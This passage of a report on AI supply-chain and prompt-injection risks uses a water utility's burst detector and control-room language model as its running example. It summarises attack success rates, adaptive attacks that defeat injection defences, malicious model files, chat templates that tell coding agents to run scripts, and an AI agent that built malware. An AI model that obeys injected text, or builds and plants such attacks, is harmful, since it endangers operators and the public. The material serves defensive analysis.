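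Attacks succeeded in 84% to 90% of trials against three small open-weight models, 56% against OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 11% against a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. Claude's 11% is an average across different types of attack. It almost never obeyed an instruction to abandon its task, but it accepted false information in 45% of trials. For maintenance work orders, false-information attacks succeeded 97% of the time across the five models. Models may readily accept a sentence such as "the chlorine reading above is a known sensor fault" because it looks like an ordinary correction.

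Watson and colleagues used synthetic documents to test GPT-4o and small models, all of which were already old when the study appeared. They counted an attack as successful if certain text appeared in the output, and did not test whether an engineer would have noticed it. They did not evaluate a dedicated defence, but suggest comparing the output with several sources, which would also help catch honest mistakes in the paperwork.

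Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *NRT-Bench*, gave language models control of a simulated nuclear power plant to study the physical consequences of attacks. Five AI agents played control-room roles such as reactor operator and safety adviser. An attacker could send up to ten messages per session, posing for example as a manager or a vendor, and saw only a short summary of each message's effect. An attack succeeded if the plant lost one of six critical safety functions. When the researchers replayed 149 recorded sessions against four models, the attacks succeeded in 8.7% to 12.1% of sessions, depending on the model.

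The four models had similar scores but different weaknesses. Fifty sessions defeated at least one model, but none defeated all four. A panel that acted only when all four agreed might therefore have stopped all these attacks, though Lee and colleagues call this an upper bound. An attacker who knew about the panel would write messages to defeat it, and requiring unanimity may also delay the right action in an emergency.

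In a larger set of sessions, ten layers of guardrails lowered the attack success rate against GPT-5.4 mini from 27% to 20%, while the rate against Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 36% to 39%. Lee and colleagues suggest this may be because the guardrails react only to structured messages, such as formal requests for action, and Claude more often put harmful steps in free prose. With both the guardrails and the AI safety adviser switched on in normal operation, attacks succeeded 1.4% of the time against GPT and 43% against Claude. The size of that gap is uncertain because it comes from 72 sessions per model, and the plant was a text simulation without realistic reactor physics. Still, a vendor that tested its guardrails with one model should not assume they will work with another.

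### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose the water utility's language model passes the test proposed earlier and gives 300 safe answers to 300 reports with hidden instructions. Its true failure rate could still be above zero. If the model fails on a fraction *p* of such reports, the chance of *n* safe answers in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

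(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. Showing that a system fails less than once in 1,000 demands takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the utility needs about 4,700 trials in total to support the same claim.

Clean records often cover far fewer attempts. *SiLR* (2026) reported no successful attacks in 60 attempts on an AI agent for power grids, and correctly gave a 95% confidence interval for the success rate that extends up to 6%. At that rate, an attacker would succeed about once in 17 tries, which would be a serious problem for a grid company.

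Industrial engineers have an established scale for this kind of claim. IEC 61508, the main international standard for the functional safety of electronic systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a safety function that a plant needs no more than once a year, the level depends on the average probability that the function fails when needed:

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Clean trials needed to show that it is below the upper limit |
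|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 30 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 300 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |

The burst detector has to act about ten times a year, so the standard would instead limit its dangerous failures per hour. Even SIL 1 requires fewer than one per 100,000 hours. To show that with the same formula, the utility would need about 300,000 hours, or 34 years, of operation without a dangerous failure, but the vendor retrains the detector every year.

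Makers of conventional safety equipment have the same problem with rare failures, so they supplement testing with other methods. They calculate the hardware's failure rate from the known failure rates of its parts, and the standard prescribes strict methods for designing and reviewing the software. This approach is harder to apply to a neural network, because its weights have no individual failure rates and a reviewer cannot find a mistake by reading them, as one could with a short control program. An operator that wants a SIL rating for the whole function will usually find it easier to get one for a simple device beside the AI, such as the pressure switch.

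The 3/*n* rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. The utility could simulate 3,000 bursts in a weekend, but every simulation would share the same simplifications about pipes and valves. If the simulator left out a kind of burst, more runs would not test the detector on it.

Xia's experiment with AI agents may prove less than its sample size suggests. Three Claude models could choose whether to use the independent meters. Under the false solar data, they caused no voltage violations in 174 unsafe requests, and Xia gives an upper bound of 2.1% on the violation rate. But those requests came from 29 distinct situations, each of which Xia ran with three models and two versions of the attack. If the result depended mostly on the situation, the number of independent trials was closer to 29, and the upper bound would be about 10%.

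Good results under normal conditions are even weaker evidence of security. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) compared eleven detectors on SWaT data, with their training data contaminated to different degrees. Detectors that performed well with clean training data did not necessarily perform well after contamination. Ordinary tests also miss backdoors, because testers do not know the trigger.

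### Attackers who adapt

Suppose a model fails on one input in a million. A test of 3,000 random inputs would miss the problem 99.7% of the time. That might be acceptable if accidents were the only concern, because the bad input would rarely come up. But an attacker would search for that input and use it every time, so the failure rate under attack could be close to 100%.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) showed how large this gap can be in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They examined 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to break its developer's rules). The defences' designers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. They had mainly tested with fixed lists of known attacks, or with automated attacks not tailored to the particular defence.

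The new attacks were adaptive, meaning the attackers changed them in response to the defence. A program wrote attacks, scored how well each one worked and used the best to write new ones. With this approach, Nasr and colleagues defeated most of the 12 defences more than 90% of the time. Two defences that mark or repeat the user's real instructions had let through as few as 1% of the fixed attacks, but let through more than 95% of the adaptive ones. The success rate of attacks on a model trained to resist injections rose from 2% to 96%. The most resistant of four filters for detecting malicious text still failed 71% of the time.

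Keeping one defence secret helped somewhat, but not nearly enough. The defence ran the model a second time with a different task and raised an alarm if the model took the same actions, since those actions must have come from the text it read and not from the user. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time when the attackers did not know about the second run. Once they knew, they wrote instructions that took effect only in the first run, and the success rate rose to 95%.

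In an online contest with more than 500 participants, the humans together beat every defence in a selected set of cases, while automated search succeeded in 69%. The comparison slightly favours the humans, because only one of them had to succeed. Operators still have reason to be suspicious of a supplier whose red teaming was entirely automated.

These results may overstate the danger to a control room. Nasr and colleagues assumed attackers with a lot of computing power, and gave some of them the filter's confidence score after each attempt. An attacker who hides instructions in a contractor's report gets no such feedback and may have only one chance. But attackers can often practise on the same commercial language model and try thousands of variations before sending anything to the utility.

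The experiments on infrastructure show the same pattern. When Xia let the attacker redesign the false solar data to beat the new check, the check approved 87% of unsafe requests in a fresh set of cases. The attacker had made the solar installations appear to be running near full power already, so the simulation predicted that lifting the limit would raise the voltage very little. Xia fixed this by starting the prediction from the limits the operator had set, which the attacker could not falsify. Further adaptive attacks still got 20% of unsafe requests through, several times the original 3.1%.

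The AI agents were also easier to fool with a different attack. Xia added a one-sentence note, supposedly from the company managing the solar installations, saying that no verification was needed. Claude Haiku 5.5 then fully approved two of the 29 unsafe requests without reading a meter. Claude Sonnet 5.5 approved one after reading 12 meters in the wrong places, and Claude Opus 5.5 approved none. The earlier 174 clean results were accurate for the two attacks in that test, but the test did not include this third attack.

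The nuclear control room results also fit this pattern, though less clearly. When the attacker generated new messages for each model, attacks succeeded 24% of the time against GPT-5.4 mini and 37.5% against Claude Haiku 4.5. In the replay of recorded sessions, the rates were 11% and 9%. Some of the difference may come from how the researchers selected the recordings. The models' ranking also reversed, so a buyer who relied on the replay alone might have chosen the model that did worse against new attacks.

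### What tests are still good for

Many real attackers do not adapt their attacks much. Dragos found unsophisticated malware in some of the July 2026 attacks on water facilities, and a hacker who uses such malware may just copy a prompt injection from a website. A test against known attacks shows whether a product would withstand this, and a product that fails can be rejected with little effort. Nasr and colleagues themselves say that filters have some practical value against opportunistic attacks.

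Adaptive tests require more resources, but they can find flaws that are easy to fix. Xia's change to the voltage prediction had almost no effect on normal operation. The vendor's engineers would probably not have found the flaw by running more random trials, because it appears only when someone deliberately makes the solar data misleading in that way.

Tests can also compare products if each faces the same kind of attacker with the same access and time. The difference between 11% and 90% in Watson and colleagues' experiment is far too large to be chance, but a difference between 9% and 12% in 149 sessions could easily be. A single score also may not show how a product handles the type of attack that matters most to the buyer. For example, a utility that lets contractors upload reports should care more about false information in documents than about attempts to make the model reveal its instructions.

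The weekly rerun of old hidden instructions proposed earlier can show whether an update has made the language model worse. Suppose the utility keeps 50 reports containing hidden instructions, all of which the model used to handle safely. If an update raises the failure rate to 10%, the utility will almost certainly notice, since the chance that all 50 still pass is only 0.5%. If the rate rises to only 1%, that chance is 60%. The reports should stay private, since a developer could train the model to pass those 50 without making it safer in general.

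Training a model on attacks can make it more resistant, but the protection may be limited to similar attacks. *QSTAformer* (2025) tested a model that judges whether a grid's voltage will remain stable after a disturbance. Under strong attacks its accuracy collapsed, even when the attacker had only partial knowledge of the model. Adding attacked examples to its training restored most of its resistance and lowered its accuracy by no more than 5%. Nasr and colleagues warn that training against a fixed set of attacks does not protect a model against new ones. They think training has produced meaningful robustness only when it keeps searching for new attacks as the model learns, and then only against the type of attack it searches for.

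A vendor's test report should state how much access and time the testers had and whether they could change their approach. Nasr and colleagues write that an evaluation can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken". An operator can reasonably have more confidence in a product that withstood a month of attacks by skilled people than in one that passed a one-hour test of 10,000 old prompts.

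### Guarantees for small models

The mathematical proofs that are sometimes possible for small models go further than a failed search for an attack. Take a very simple burst detector that looks at the pressure drops *d*₁ and *d*₂ at two sensors, measured in bar, and reports a burst if its score is above 50:

score = 40*d*₁ + 20*d*₂

In a recorded burst with drops of 1.0 and 0.8 bar, the score is 56. If an attacker can shift each reading by at most 0.05 bar, the score can fall by at most 40 × 0.05 + 20 × 0.05 = 3, to 53. The detector will therefore report this burst under any attack within that limit.

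A neural network performs many such calculations in layers, with a simple nonlinear step after each. Engineers can calculate the range of possible values in the first layer, use it to calculate the range in the second, and continue to the output. The calculated ranges are usually wider than the real ones, and the excess grows from layer to layer. In a large network, the final range may be so wide that it includes both "burst" and "normal" even if no attack could change the network's answer.

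Exact methods avoid this problem but can take exponentially longer as the network grows. In 2017 researchers at Stanford University used one to prove safety properties of aircraft collision avoidance networks with 300 neurons each. Later methods can handle larger networks, though some give a guarantee that holds only with high probability. A detector that reads a few pressure sensors could well be small enough for a useful proof, but the proof is much harder to get if the vendor builds the detector from a large open-weight model. The utility could reasonably ask whether a smaller model would detect bursts almost as well.

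Even a complete proof covers only the conditions stated in it. The proof in the example does not cover a shift of 0.2 bar, an attacker who controls a third input, or a burst that is not in the records. It also shows only that the answer stays the same, so it could hold for a detector that wrongly calls a burst "normal". Language models have a more basic problem, because nobody has a good definition of *ε* that separates text changes that should affect the answer from those that should not. Adding the word "not" to a maintenance report is a tiny change that should affect the answer, while adding a hidden paragraph is a large change that should not.

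It is often easier to prove something about the controls around a model than about the model itself. In Xia's design, if a customer's meter readings have not been falsified and the predicted voltage rise is accurate to within a known error, the voltage at that meter cannot exceed the limit by more than the combined error, no matter what the solar equipment reports. The guarantee does not cover places without a meter. At the water utility, engineers could prove that the pump controller enforces its safe bounds whatever the detector sends, without knowing anything about the detector's weights.

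## What goes into an AI component, and where has its supply chain been compromised?

The water utility can test its burst detector and limit what the detector can do to the pumps, but the utility did not make the detector. The vendor made only the last part, starting from another company's model and adding software libraries that strangers maintain. An attacker can therefore tamper with the detector long before anyone installs it in the pumping station.

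### Where the burst detector came from

The first ingredient is data. Several technology companies train models on whatever long time series (measurements taken at regular intervals) they can get, then publish the weights. Google, for example, trained TimesFM partly on search trends and Wikipedia page visits. Suppose the detector's base model, the pretrained model it starts from, is one of these. Its developer uploaded the weights to Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform that OpenAI's agents broke into in July 2026. The vendor downloaded them, trained the model further on pressure records from several water utilities, and installed the result on a small industrial computer.

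| Layer | Who controls it | What an attacker there could change |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | Whoever publishes the records that the developer collects; for the yearly retraining, the utility | What the model learns to treat as normal |
| Base model | Its developer | Any behaviour, in every product built on the model |
| Further training | The vendor | How the detector responds to particular pressure patterns |
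| File format | The developer and the vendor, who choose it | With some formats, code that runs as soon as somebody opens the file |
| Software libraries | Their maintainers, often volunteers | Anything on a machine that loads the library |
| Model repository | Hugging Face, and whoever holds the account name | Which file the vendor receives when it asks for a model by name |
| Hosting service | The cloud company where the vendor trains and stores the detector | The finished weights, before delivery |
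| Device | The computer's manufacturer, then the utility | What the detector reads, and whether its commands reach the pumps |
| Updates | The vendor, through its maintenance account | All the software and weights, at any later date |

The utility controls only its own records and, after delivery, the device. It has a contract with the vendor, but the vendor may have none with the base model's developer, because open-weight models usually come with a standard licence that disclaims responsibility for defects.

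Attackers can also pursue different aims at different layers. Someone who corrupts the base model's training data affects every product built on it, but probably knows nothing about this town's pumps. With a stolen vendor maintenance account, an attacker can reach fewer customers but could replace the detector right away.

### The language model in the control room

The utility has none of the files for the language model that its control room staff consult. The cloud company and the model's developer control the weights, the software, the filters, and the standing instructions that the model receives before each question. They can change any of these without the utility installing anything. Many providers let customers request a fixed version of a model but eventually retire that version.

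The utility still controls the documents that the model reads and the program that sends it questions. That program is often a gateway, which passes requests to models from many companies. Incident reports from LiteLLM (2026), the maker of a popular open-source gateway, show that changes to other companies' software can cause problems without any attacker. In February 2026 Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, began sending optional settings that other companies' clouds did not support. LiteLLM forwarded them anyway, and affected requests failed for about three hours. In July a poorly documented change in how Claude models use system messages, combined with a mistake in LiteLLM's own code, doubled or tripled some customers' daily bills, although the answers were still correct.

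Control room staff would notice the first problem immediately and the second when the bill arrived. But if an update made the model rate chlorine alarms as slightly less urgent, the utility might not notice unless it reran its old test questions.

### Model files that run code

A model file ideally contains only numbers and a description of how to arrange them. Pickle, a Python format long used for models, instead stores instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and these instructions can call other programs. If the vendor opens a malicious pickle file, the attacker's code runs before the model classifies any pressure readings.

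In February 2025 the security firm ReversingLabs reported two models on Hugging Face that contained malicious code in broken pickle files. Hugging Face's scanner had not flagged them as unsafe. Python runs a pickle's instructions in order, so malicious code can run before Python reaches the broken part of the file. *nullifAI*, an entry from the open-source software foundation CNCF, records that Hugging Face removed the models within 24 hours and that its scanner can now detect threats in broken files. ReversingLabs thought the models looked like a proof of concept.

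A year later, the scanners still missed a simpler attack. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (halaali198, 2026) described a supposed language model that contained no weights, only a 10.2-kilobyte pickle file. The file opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets an attacker type commands on the victim's computer. The upload had been online for three days and had 108 downloads. The scanners had either reported no problem or not finished checking it.

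Safetensors, a newer format, removes this risk. A safetensors file holds the model's weights, which are numbers, and a short description of them, but no executable code. Hive Security recommends extra scrutiny of any model that is not offered in this format. A safetensors file can still carry a backdoor as easily as a pickle can if the backdoor is in the weights themselves. A model download also usually includes other files, which may contain code.

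Attackers used those other files in November 2026. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a fake Llama model that the security firm JFrog found. The model's configuration file pointed to the attacker's Python code. If the user had enabled the option to trust the repository's code, it would run before any weights loaded. The apparent author was an AI agent running on ARTEX, the penetration testing framework in the FBI's December warning. The agent tested the malware on its own machine and published its own database password.

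Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the attacker's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no real victim. Hugging Face gave no warning about one of the later models, even though it had no weights. In June, *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2026) reported a flaw in the platform's own software that let malicious models run code.

### Instructions for AI agents

A model file can also carry instructions aimed at an AI agent. Language models in GGUF, a format for running them on one's own computer, include a chat template, a small script that formats every prompt. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that the security firm malspark scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models, all still online on 27 November.

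In three of them, typing "What is" triggers an instruction for coding agents to download and run a script. The other two have a remote access trojan (a program that lets an attacker control the computer) attached after the weights, in a part of the file that the software running the model does not read. On 26 November somebody changed the templates of these two so that every reply began with a command that would unpack and run the trojan if a person or an agent executed it.

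malspark's headline counts more than 2,400 victims, but the figure is for downloads, and one person can download a model several times. The two models with the trojan account for 1,946 of the 2,428 downloads, and copies from before 26 November lack the command that starts it. Still, the case is relevant to utilities. A technician who wants a chatbot for a pumping station without internet access might put such a model on a laptop, perhaps the one with the software for programming the pump controllers.

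### Abandoned and imitated names

Developers usually fetch a model from Hugging Face by the author's account name and the model's name. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) showed that when an author deletes an account, anyone can re-register the account name and upload a different model under the same model name. If the vendor's yearly retraining script downloads the detector's base model by name, it could fetch a stranger's model even though the script hasn't changed.

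The vendor would normally notice a deleted model because the download would fail. The swap is harder to spot if one company buys another and transfers its models to a new account. Hugging Face then redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so downloads still appear to work. If the old account is later deleted, a stranger can register its name and break the redirect. Saraf and Balassiano found reusable names in thousands of open-source projects.

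The researchers also demonstrated the attack on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services that offer models from Hugging Face. Each time, they registered an abandoned name, uploaded a model with a reverse shell, and gained access to the environment that ran it. On Google's service, their access was limited to one container, an isolated part of the system. Google now checks daily for models whose authors have disappeared. A vendor can protect itself by keeping its own copy of the model or requesting an exact version by its cryptographic fingerprint.

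Criminals can also make up a plausible name. In May 2026 HiddenLayer, another security firm, found a copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a model that removes personal information from text. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the copy reproduced the original's description almost word for word and included a program that installed password-stealing malware on Windows. The copy became the top trending model on the platform. Glitchwire reports about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, but HiddenLayer suspected that the attackers had inflated the count, so a high download count is a poor reason to trust a model.

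An intruder in the repository itself could do more damage than any impostor. Mitchell's *Hugging Face hit by AI agent intrusion in production* (2026) reports that the July break-in at Hugging Face began with a malicious dataset in the company's data-processing pipeline. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the intruders reached some internal datasets and service credentials, but the company found no sign that they had altered public models. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out that finding no unauthorised package does not prove the intruders lacked the access to publish one.

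### Software packages

The most harmful documented cases involve the ordinary software around models. In March 2026 a criminal group called TeamPCP took over Trivy, a program that scans code for vulnerabilities. LiteLLM's build system automatically installed the latest version of Trivy. Dholakia and Jaff explain in *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) that every step of the build shared one environment, so the scanner could read the passwords for publishing LiteLLM. On 24 March the attackers used those passwords to put two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public source of Python packages.

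The malware copied passwords and cloud keys. One of the two versions ran whenever Python started, even if no program used LiteLLM, and another package could have installed LiteLLM without the user's knowledge. A mistake by the attackers led to the malware's discovery. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* describes how the malware kept starting new copies of itself until a developer's computer ran out of memory. The developer traced the problem and published the findings.

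The Hacker News (2026) reports that the malicious versions were online for about 40 minutes, while NHS Digital reports almost three hours. Several organisations suffered confirmed harm from the wider campaign. Mercor, an AI company, said the malicious LiteLLM versions had affected it. Attackers used credentials stolen through Trivy to enter the security firm Checkmarx's code repositories. They also went through Trivy to take about 91.7 gigabytes of compressed data from a European Commission cloud account. Those two attacks did not depend on AI software. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) reports that the campaign compromised another package, telnyx, three days after LiteLLM.

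Semgrep's *Shai-Hulud Themed Malware Found in the PyTorch Lightning AI Training Library* (2026) reports that two malicious versions of PyTorch Lightning appeared on 30 April. Developers use the library to train many kinds of models, including time-series forecasters, so the burst detector's vendor could plausibly use it. The malware stole credentials as soon as a program loaded the library. If it found a password for publishing packages on npm, the main source of JavaScript packages, it added itself to those packages too.

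The malware also targeted the developers' AI tools by changing the settings of infected projects so that it would run again whenever somebody opened one in Claude Code. A vendor that deleted the bad version of Lightning could still reinfect its computers by opening one of these projects.

Reinhardt reports in *Mini Shai-Hulud hit PyTorch Lightning* that the malicious versions of Lightning were online for 42 minutes and that the package has 11.6 million downloads a month. That averages roughly 11,000 downloads every 42 minutes, though many of them would be of older versions. On 11 May, attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and of mistralai, the Python package from the French AI company Mistral. LiteLLM was not affected by this attack because it contacts Mistral's models without using the package.

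LiteLLM tightened its release process after March, but on 21 October the company's own pipeline built, signed and published another malicious version. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that hackers used stolen access tokens for GitHub, which hosts the code, to submit and approve the malicious packages. The signature was genuine, so checking it would not have helped. The official container image was safe in March, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), but in October the malicious version also reached the container registries. Customers using the company's private enterprise release were unaffected.

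### Has an attack reached an infrastructure operator through its AI?

None of these cases shows an attacker entering a power, water or transport operator's systems through its AI. The closest thing to evidence is a list that the security firm CloudSEK compiled from files stolen in the March campaign. The list has more than 2,500 potentially exposed organisations, including the Finnish power company Fortum, the German railway Deutsche Bahn, and the telecoms companies Orange and Vodafone. CloudSEK counted 823 exposed secrets for Fortum, such as passwords and keys.

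CloudSEK marks all four as high-confidence matches, but that confidence is about whose systems the files came from, not whether anybody used the stolen secrets. The data cover Trivy and a Checkmarx tool as well as LiteLLM, so an operator may be on the list without any AI being involved. The files came from systems that build and test software, which are normally separate from the networks that control turbines or signals. CloudSEK sells a product for monitoring AI infrastructure, so it has some interest in making the incident look large.

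The operators on the list still have reason to act, because a copied cloud key works until somebody replaces it. The FBI warned in July that criminals would probably use the stolen credentials long after the original attack. If Fortum or another operator has since found an intruder, it may not have said so publicly.

### How weights differ from ordinary software

In all these cases the malicious part was code or text, not a backdoor in the model's weights. One explanation is that stealing passwords is easier and gets results sooner than training a backdoor into a model. Another is that investigators rarely find backdoors because they have no reliable way to look for them, in which case the lack of known cases is little evidence that backdoors are uncommon.

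Ordinary software is usually built from source code that a reviewer can read. For some open-source programs, anybody can repeat the build and check that the result matches the published file exactly. A rougher comparison can also help. Dholakia and Jaff found no malicious code in LiteLLM's main source code after the March attack, so someone who compared the package with the source could have spotted the additions.

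A model's weights have no readable source code. The nearest equivalent is the training data together with the training program and its settings, and developers of open-weight models rarely publish all of these. With everything available, the vendor could still have trouble reproducing the weights because computers round numbers. In the standard 64-bit format,

(10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ = 0, but (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 = 1

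The order of the additions therefore affects the result. Large training runs divide the work among many processors, and the order can vary from run to run. Small differences then grow over thousands of training steps, so two runs on identical data can produce different weights without tampering. Engineers can often force a fixed order on the same hardware, but this slows training, and repeating a large training run could cost millions of dollars.

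Model versions are also harder to compare than software versions. When a programmer fixes a bug, a reviewer can read the changed lines. Further training typically makes small changes to a large share of a model's weights, and a reviewer who reads a billion such changes learns almost nothing about what the model will do differently.

Few water utilities read the source code of their billing system, and many commercial vendors would not let them, so these differences matter less in practice. But a utility can usually pay a specialist to examine a suspicious program. The specialist has much less to work with if the suspicious part is a few million model weights that seem to detect pipe bursts well.

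### One model in many products

When researchers disclosed a serious flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging library, in December 2021, operators could at least search their computers for its files. They would have a harder time finding a flawed base model. Further training changes the weights, so the finished model's file no longer matches the one the vendor downloaded, and the vendor may not tell customers which base model it used. An expert with both sets of weights can often tell they are related, but vendors sometimes encrypt theirs.

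The name of one of the poisoned GGUF models, Huihui-Qwen3.5-9B-abliterated-GGUF, shows how many parties can handle a model. The Chinese company Alibaba makes the Qwen models. "Abliterated" means that someone altered the model to stop it refusing requests, and "GGUF" means that someone converted it to that format. A third party then added the trojan. This name preserves much of the model's history, but a vendor could sell the same weights under a name that reveals none of it, such as "PumpGuard 4".

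Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot now make most of the best open-weight language models. Attackers seem to exploit these models' popularity, since four of malspark's five malicious models have Qwen in their names, and the fake model with the reverse shell in March was also presented as a Qwen model. This doesn't suggest that Alibaba put anything harmful in the original Qwen models. Some governments worry that Chinese law could require a developer to help the country's intelligence services, for instance by adding a backdoor. An operator that wants to avoid Chinese models may not know whether it already has one, because an American or European vendor could have trained it further and renamed it.

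An operator that runs an open-weight model on its own computers doesn't have to send its questions to the developer, as it would with a model on the developer's servers. The weights cannot send data to the developer by themselves, but the operator still has to trust the software that runs them.

Concentration also weakens backups. Suppose the utility buys a second burst detector from a different vendor, expecting the two to fail independently. If half of all vendors use one base model, a fifth use another, and three more models have a tenth each, the chance that two randomly chosen vendors use the same one is

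0.5² + 0.2² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.32

These shares are invented, and there seems to be no public count of the base models inside industrial products. With these shares, the utility would have almost a one in three chance of buying two detectors built on the same base model. Both could then miss the same unusual burst or respond to the same hidden trigger. A fixed pressure switch is cheaper than a second detector and has no base model.

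## What can an operator demand from suppliers, and what do documents and signatures prove?

The simplest way for the water utility to find out which base model its burst detector uses is to ask the vendor. The vendor may refuse to answer, or may not know. Several laws cover information in supply chains, but few give an operator the right to an answer. Most require either the buyer to ask or the seller to keep records for the authorities.

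### Who owes information to whom

| Rule | Who has the duty | What they must do | The gap for the water utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2, Article 21 | The utility | Manage the security of its relationships with direct suppliers | Suppliers have no duty to answer |
| AI Act, Article 25(4) | Providers of high-risk systems and their component suppliers | Agree in writing on the information the provider needs | Most open-source components are exempt |
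| AI Act, Article 53 | Developers of general-purpose models | Document the model for companies that build on it | Most open-source models are exempt |
| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 13 | The vendor, as manufacturer | Check third-party components and list them | The utility has no right to see the list |
| NERC CIP-013 (US) | Grid companies | Plan for the risks that suppliers bring | Water utilities are outside its scope |
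| DORA | Financial firms and their technology providers | Put certain terms in contracts and accept oversight | Only the financial sector benefits |

NIS2 requires the utility to consider each direct supplier's vulnerabilities, the quality of its products and how securely it develops them. The detector's vendor and the cloud company are direct suppliers, but the developer of the base model is not. If the vendor won't say where its model came from, the utility has to decide whether to accept that risk.

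Under a more detailed Commission regulation of October 2024, contracts should, where appropriate, cover security requirements, notice of incidents, audits, vulnerability handling and the use of subcontractors. The regulation applies to cloud companies, data centres and other digital firms, so the company that hosts the control room's language model has a fuller list to follow than the utility does. The utility can copy that list into its own contracts.

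The AI Act comes closer to creating a right to information, though mainly for the vendor. Once the postponed rules apply, Article 25(4) will require the provider of a high-risk system and its component suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the provider needs to comply. Suppliers that release a component to the public under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat the ability to generate language, images or video as a sign of a general-purpose model, so a model that only forecasts time series is probably too specialised to qualify. If a vendor built its detector on an open-source model of this kind, it would still have to show that the detector is robust, but Article 25(4) would not require the model's developer to provide information, access or help.

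Since August 2025, Article 53 has required developers of general-purpose models to tell companies that build on their models what the models can and cannot do, and what type of data was used to train them. For the control room's language model, this documentation would normally go to the cloud company, and the utility would see whatever the cloud company passed on.

Article 25(4) still requires a written agreement for open-weight language models, but Article 53 exempts their developers from the documentation duty if the licence is open enough and the model has no systemic risk. It is also doubtful whether a developer who posts weights on a website "supplies" everyone who downloads them.

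From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require the vendor to exercise due diligence so that third-party components, including free ones, do not make its product insecure. The vendor will also have to draw up a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of at least the components that the product uses directly. In slides about the Act, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI, 2024) explained that vendors must give the list to the authorities on request but need not publish it.

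Since 2020, the supply chain standard CIP-013 has required American grid companies to have a security plan for their more important control systems. The plan must include how vendors report incidents and vulnerabilities, how the grid company checks that software is genuine, and how it controls vendors' remote access. The standard explicitly excludes the terms of contracts and whether vendors keep to them, so a grid company can comply even if its vendor refuses every clause it proposes.

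Banks have much stronger rights. DORA requires their contracts for critical functions to include access, inspection and audit rights, help during incidents, and a plan for leaving the provider. European authorities also oversee the most important technology providers directly. They named the first 19 in November 2025, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. They can inspect these companies and fine them for obstructing an inspection. Small banks benefit even if they could never have negotiated an audit right with Microsoft alone.

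### What to ask an equipment vendor

None of these laws lists questions about AI inside industrial equipment. The joint guidance on AI in OT does, though it is only advice. CISA and its partners want operators to demand:

- explicit details of the AI features in a product, with an SBOM;
- the supply chain of the models, including where they are hosted;
- notice if the vendor finds signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action;
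- a policy on the operator's data, including where the vendor stores it and whether it may train on it;
- control over when AI features are on or off.

The third demand goes further than an ordinary promise to report vulnerabilities. Suppose the vendor learns that its detector in another town mistook a fire crew for a burst. No hacker was involved and the software has no bug in the usual sense, so the vendor might quietly adjust that town's settings. A notice clause would require it to warn its other customers.

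The demand about data involves a trade-off. CISA warns that pressure and flow readings, which would otherwise soon lose their value, may persist in statistical form inside a model trained on them. Such readings can show when a factory or hospital is busy. But the vendor needs records of pipe bursts to improve the detector, and one town has only about ten bursts a year. If every utility refuses to share its records, they all get a worse detector. A reasonable compromise is to let the vendor use the records to train this product only, and require it to delete its copies afterwards.

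### Four kinds of technical evidence

A vendor's answers are only claims until somebody checks them. Engineers have borrowed four kinds of evidence from ordinary software:

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| File hash | Two files are identical | Who made the file, and whether it is safe |
| Signature | A particular signer approved exactly these files | Whether the signer knew what was in them |
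| Build record | Which inputs and which process produced the files | Whether the inputs were sound |
| AI bill of materials | What its author declares to be in the system | Whether the declaration is true and complete |

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The common SHA-256 method turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one weight produces a different number, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. If the utility records the detector's hash at delivery, it can recalculate the hash every month to detect any change to the file.

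A hash check works only if the expected hash comes from somewhere the attacker can't reach. If the developer publishes it on the download page, an intruder who replaces the file can replace the hash too. People also disagree about which files the hash should cover. *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (2025), a record of an industry meeting, lists this among practitioners' open questions, along with how to tell whether a model labelled as a version of Llama on Hugging Face really is one.

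### How a signature works

A signature connects the hashes to a person or company. OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, released a tool for signing models of any size or format, which Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, describe. The process has four steps:

1. The developer's program calculates a hash for every file in the release and puts the hashes in a list.
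2. The developer signs the list with a private key, a secret number that nobody else should have.
3. The vendor's program recalculates the hashes from the downloaded files and compares them with the list.
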